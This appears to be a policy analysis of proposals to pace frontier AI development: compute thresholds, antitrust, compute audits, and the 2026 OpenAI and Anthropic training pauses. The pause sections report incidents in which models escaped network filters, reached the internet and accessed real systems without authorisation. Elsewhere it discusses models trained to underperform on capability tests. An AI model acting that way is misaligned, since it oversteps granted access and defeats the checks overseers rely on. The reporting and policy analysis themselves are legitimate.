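The line is hard to draw using training compute. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases* says Anthropic proposed mandatory testing for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or for developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research and development. Hot Air objects that the 10^25 threshold would catch small companies, since today's frontier models use about 10^27 operations and California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26.

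A training run of 10^25 operations costs roughly $22 million at the earlier prices. A well-funded start-up could afford that, so the objection has some force. But Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 on the ECI, would have fallen below even that threshold, and GPT-5 itself would have fallen below a threshold of 10^26 if Epoch's estimate is right. Training compute is a poor way to identify followers that have learned to build capable models with less of it, so an exemption should probably depend on measured capability too.

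### Would the leaders write the rules?

Critics of Amodei's plan say that leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, who argues that limiting the rules to frontier laboratories would let companies with large legal teams write them and then shut others out. Hot Air adds that the outside auditors would come from a movement with close ties to Anthropic, although the plan also allows government evaluators.

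The lobbying record gives more specific grounds for suspicion. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but objected in a post on X that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill. Common Dreams reports that this bill would override certain state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Zvi reports that Amodei now says federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic's response to a bill with those provisions would be better evidence than either statement.

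Self-regulation carries the same risk. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, but they themselves prefer a new government agency that would promote competition as well as safety. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nobody can rely on the industry to restrain itself. Amodei takes bank supervisors as a model for evaluators, but Karpf argues that these supervisors have influence only because the government can punish banks.

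The AI Futures Project thinks compute shares are harder to abuse than risk assessments, because every company faces the same number and violations are easier to prove. That protects companies from unequal enforcement, but the number can still favour some of them. For example, a 70% serving floor suits companies that already have customers, and an allowance based on 2026 spending suits those that were large that year.

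Fist and colleagues say that pacing policy shouldn't concentrate power in a small set of companies. The IFP report their article is based on adds that policy shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. A training cap avoids concentrating power better than a serving floor does, because it lets small developers train on the same scale as large ones.

### Can companies agree among themselves?

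Companies that agreed to slow down together could break American antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or simply restricting output, as illegal without examining their effects. For other agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

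A pacing agreement could count as an output restriction because it limits the quantity, quality or pace of what competitors produce. If a court saw it only as an output restriction, it probably wouldn't accept safety as a justification. The firm thinks companies would be legally safer if they invested jointly in safety research and each chose its own development schedule. An existing law on cooperative research gives only partial protection.

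Pachocki's common limits, a shared waiting period or a shared training cap would all run into this problem directly if companies adopted them by private agreement. A shared serving floor might look less like a cartel because it would put more AI service on the market and probably lower prices, but it would still restrict the development of better products. A company can adopt any of these rules alone, and it can use outside evaluators without an agreement with competitors.

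Amodei acknowledges the problem in a footnote that mentions government mediation or antitrust waivers. A law that set the limits would make a private agreement unnecessary, and could also bind a follower that did not want to join one.

### How auditors could check that serving is serving

Auditors would first need to know how many chips a company has. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that computing power is easier to monitor than data or algorithms, because chips are physical, measurable and concentrated in a few companies. Purchase records, rental contracts and electricity use can help confirm the total.

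Auditors would next check whether the amount of text customers receive matches the number of chips the company says are serving them. With a model of 100 billion active parameters, an Nvidia H100 chip working at 10% of its peak speed would produce almost 500 tokens a second, so a million chip-hours should yield about 1.8 trillion tokens. If the company's records show only half as many, it has to explain what the chips were doing. The 10% is an assumption, which auditors could replace by measuring the speed of the company's own systems.

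They would also have to check that the customers are real, because an affiliate could pose as a customer and send back training data. Checking payments, contracts and samples of traffic would help expose this. The AI Futures Project wants companies to promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Auditors would then inspect training data for text that came from serving.

These checks have to be accurate because the research allowance is so small. In the example, the leader serves 700 units and may use 50 for capabilities. It could double its capabilities research by labelling another 50 units of it as serving, which is only 7% of the serving total. A looser rule that allowed 300 units for capabilities would be easier to enforce, since the same 50 hidden units would increase capabilities research by only a sixth.

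The AI Futures Project thinks auditors embedded in the companies, backed by government enforcement, should be enough within the United States. If the penalties were harsh, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough without auditors, though the group would still prefer to have them. AI systems could do some of the auditing, since their memory can be deleted after they read confidential material. Zvi reports that companies have so far given evaluators less than full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. A law would probably have to specify what auditors may see.

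### Why international checks have to be stronger

A government can deceive inspectors in ways that a company usually can't. It might tamper with equipment before delivery, control who enters a data centre or stop witnesses from speaking. It would also be harder for the United States and China to agree on auditors than for the US government to choose them by itself.

For these reasons, the AI Futures Project wants hardware checks for an international agreement. One option is a network tap, which observes the data passing between chips and could reveal the heavy traffic of pretraining. Another is to modify data centres so that their chips can serve models but can't easily train them. If neither was ready in time, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips temporarily. IFP recommends preparing now by building test facilities and one fully verifiable data centre.

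Inspectors would also have to look for chips that a country hadn't declared, which the AI Futures Project calls "dark compute". A country needs fewer hidden chips to break a stricter limit. In a month, about 1,600 H100 chips could complete a training run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations, and 16 could reach the 10^22 threshold for approval. Inspectors couldn't enforce either threshold by checking only large data centres.

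### Which rules depend most on separating serving from research?

A rule that counts the compute used for each purpose must distinguish serving from research more reliably than other rules do. Those rules need different information, some of which is harder to obtain.

| Rule | What auditors have to establish | Dependence on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Serving floor | How much compute really serves outsiders, and where the output goes | Very high |
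| Cap on research compute | How much compute goes to research | Very high |
| Safety-research floor | Whether the company published the work | Low |
| Training cap | The size of each run, including generated training data | Medium |
| Minimum model age or waiting period | Which models helped with research | Medium |
| Capability threshold | What each model can do | Low |
| Risk limit | How dangerous the company's whole operation is | Low |

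Requiring companies to publish their results helps a minimum on safety-research compute work, because a company has little reason to do secret capabilities work if it must share the results. A training cap depends on the line between training and serving mainly when a company generates training data, since this can look like ordinary serving.

Age limits and waiting periods require auditors to examine how staff use models and decide whether a piece of programming counts as AI research. Contractors make this harder, because a company could pay an outside firm to do the research with a newer model. If auditors find on day 90 that a company broke a 60-day wait, they can do little to prevent the harm, whereas a nine-month limit gives them much longer to intervene.

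Capability thresholds and risk limits largely avoid the accounting problem, but a company might train its model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's research records. For a risk limit, auditors would also have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and defend that estimate against a company that could lose billions of dollars if the estimate was too high.

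## What did the training pauses of 2026 do to the companies that paused?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training in 2026 without visible commercial harm. Both kept serving customers, and their revenue grew. But the completed halts lasted only weeks and covered only part of each company's research, so they are weak evidence about an agreement that would slow training for years. Most of the details also come from the companies themselves.

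| Company and date | Length | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Products and other research | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Not disclosed | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | The attack, and a new model's hacking ability |
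| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Service to customers | A model in training reached the internet |
| Anthropic, August | Several weeks | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Service to customers | Claude models broke into real systems during tests |
| Anthropic, November to January | At least six weeks | The start of pretraining for its next model | Other research and service to customers | A higher standard of safety |

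### OpenAI's August pause

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It also halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products and other research continued.

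A second concern arose on 7 August, when OpenAI said it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and slowed that model's development too (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). It held back its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

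OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the large run. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the quick release doesn't show that the pause had no effect. The released model was far enough along for OpenAI to test its hacking skills in early August. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and that tighter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it hasn't published figures for either.

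OpenAI now uses automated systems to monitor its frontier models during reinforcement learning with tools, and the extra computation this requires will outlast the pause. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. By the operation counts used earlier, this increases a run's total computation by 5% if it trains on every attempt and by 15% if it keeps only one attempt in ten. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI would lose the equivalent of two and a half to seven weeks of reinforcement learning a year. Its two-week and 11-day pauses total about three and a half weeks, so monitoring may eventually reduce training more than the pauses did.

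### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's second pause has also ended. The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an internal model trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog exploited a weak network filter to consult an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours because an automatic shutdown failed.

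This pause was shorter than the one in August but broader in one way, because it also stopped internal use of the frontier models. Most proposals to limit training would allow that use. Staff may still have been able to use older models.

OpenAI used the pause to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in the widely used compression software Brotli (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). Some of the compute therefore went to security rather than to paying customers. This is consistent with the expectation that companies would mostly move freed chips to serving customers, because a company has little reason to find new customers for chips it expects to need again within days.

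Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the work succeeded. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### Anthropic's August pause

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, disclosed that the company had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks, tools and graders that a model practises with. In three earlier incidents, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests. UK AISI had separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

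Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the time Anthropic published the post, though some high-risk environments remained paused. Anthropic hasn't said what share of its training stopped.

Less than two weeks before this disclosure, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. OpenAI had also announced its two-week pause only after it ended. Other companies therefore couldn't have responded to either pause while it was happening, and an agreement that relied on such announcements would have the same problem.

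The two companies also paused at roughly the same time, so comparing them with each other can't show what a leader loses by pausing alone.

### Anthropic's changes in the spring

Anthropic had made larger changes in April, before any of these incidents. For about a month it allowed no changes to its production reinforcement learning environments, and it found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off pretraining and reinforcement learning, and stopped developing most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

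Judging by Sacra's ratio of revenue to compute spending, Anthropic's revenue still grew from under $5 billion in the first quarter to almost $12 billion in the second, even while most feature development had stopped. But the freeze applied to changes in the training environments, not to training itself, so this is better evidence about pausing product work than about pausing training.

Anthropic had finished Mythos-class models in February but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In a reply to a critic, which thezvi reprinted, Amodei said the delay probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was defending the company's safety record, so he had a reason to emphasise the loss.

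Anthropic's main loss was its lead in the models customers could buy, since it could still use the withheld models in its own research.

### Did revenue suffer?

The pauses show that a company can keep serving customers while some of its training is stopped. OpenAI trains and tests new models in different environments from the ones that serve customers, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It could therefore shut down the training environments while customers kept using its released models.

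Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, which included its August pause, was about $17 billion, more than in the first half of the year.

OpenAI's reported revenue rose during its pauses too, but the company launched Astra between them. Its revenue had been tripling every year, and at that rate it would have grown by about 14% between 18 August, when OpenAI announced the first pause, and 1 October, when the second ended. Such growth would make a modest loss from the pauses very hard to detect.

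Any harm from lost training would also take time to show up in revenue. In August, customers were paying for models the companies had finished months earlier. If the pauses weakened later models, sales would suffer only once customers could compare those models with competitors' products.

### Why short pauses barely affect the gap

The pauses were too short for a capability index to measure their effect reliably. If a leader gains 15 points a year on the ECI, stopping all progress for 11 days reduces its gain by less than half a point, and stopping for two weeks reduces it by about 0.6 points. The actual reductions were probably smaller because other research continued. Differences this small are within the margin of error of a model's score.

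The effects of a long slowdown would also take longer to appear. A follower that needs a year to catch up can't do so during a pause of a few weeks, and prices won't fall much until cheaper competitors match the leader's products. OpenAI and Anthropic could treat their pauses as brief interruptions and keep their staff, chip contracts and growth plans, but an agreement lasting several years might force them to change all three.

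### Is Anthropic's six-week delay substantial?

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. According to the Associated Press, he called the delay "substantial" because leads in AI usually amount to only months.

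Chinese laboratories probably trail by six to eight months, and six weeks is about a fifth of that. For an American rival two or three months behind, six weeks is half the gap or more. By this comparison, Amodei is right that a leader could notice the difference.

But the comparison assumes that delaying one training run by six weeks sets the whole company back six weeks. Allowing for other research continuing, Lifland estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later. At 15 ECI points a year, that delay amounts to about 0.1 points, compared with 1.7 for a complete six-week stop.

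Anthropic can also improve its methods while it waits. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by three- to tenfold a year, six weeks of improvement would have the same effect as 13% to 30% more training compute. Customers would get the next model later, but it would probably be somewhat better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November. The benefit would be smaller if the improvements came too late to use in pretraining.

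Anthropic now also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors. It can keep using older models in the meantime, so it loses only the extra help the new model would have given. If all research stopped for 14 days each time, a company that finished a new model every three months would lose about 15% of its research time. The actual loss should be much smaller.

Investors didn't seem worried by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading. One day's price change is poor evidence of how investors saw the delay, because Amodei announced it in a long essay that also proposed new laws, and other news may have affected the shares. But the rise doesn't support the idea that shareholders will necessarily punish a company for slowing down.

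Outsiders also don't know how firm the November date was, so they can't tell how much of the six weeks was a sacrifice. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could check its internal plans if the company gave them access and let them publish their findings.

### Google's releases while Anthropic waited

Google released several Gemini 4 models around the time Anthropic's delay began. Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026) dates Carbon to 10 November, Hydrogen to 12 November and Neon to 18 November. Anthropic hasn't said which day in November its pretraining was due to start, so some of these releases may have come before the delay. Google had already made a fourth model, Argon, generally available on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

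Anthropic still had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, when Neon came out:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 61 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |

These scores come from one edition of the index, so they show where the companies stood in November rather than how far each had moved during the pauses. OpenAI was close behind Anthropic despite halting training twice. Neon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, so Anthropic's overall lead didn't extend to coding, the skill closest to AI research.

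Google can't have developed these models in response to the delay, because it had released all of them before Anthropic announced the delay. Pretraining also takes weeks or months, so Google must have begun work on them well before November.

Google built Neon by adapting Carbon and released it eight days later. This suggests that a company can release a competitive product without a new pretraining run, and Anthropic could do the same while it waits. The delay will matter more in 2027, when Anthropic's next model arrives six weeks later than planned and may face stronger competitors as a result.
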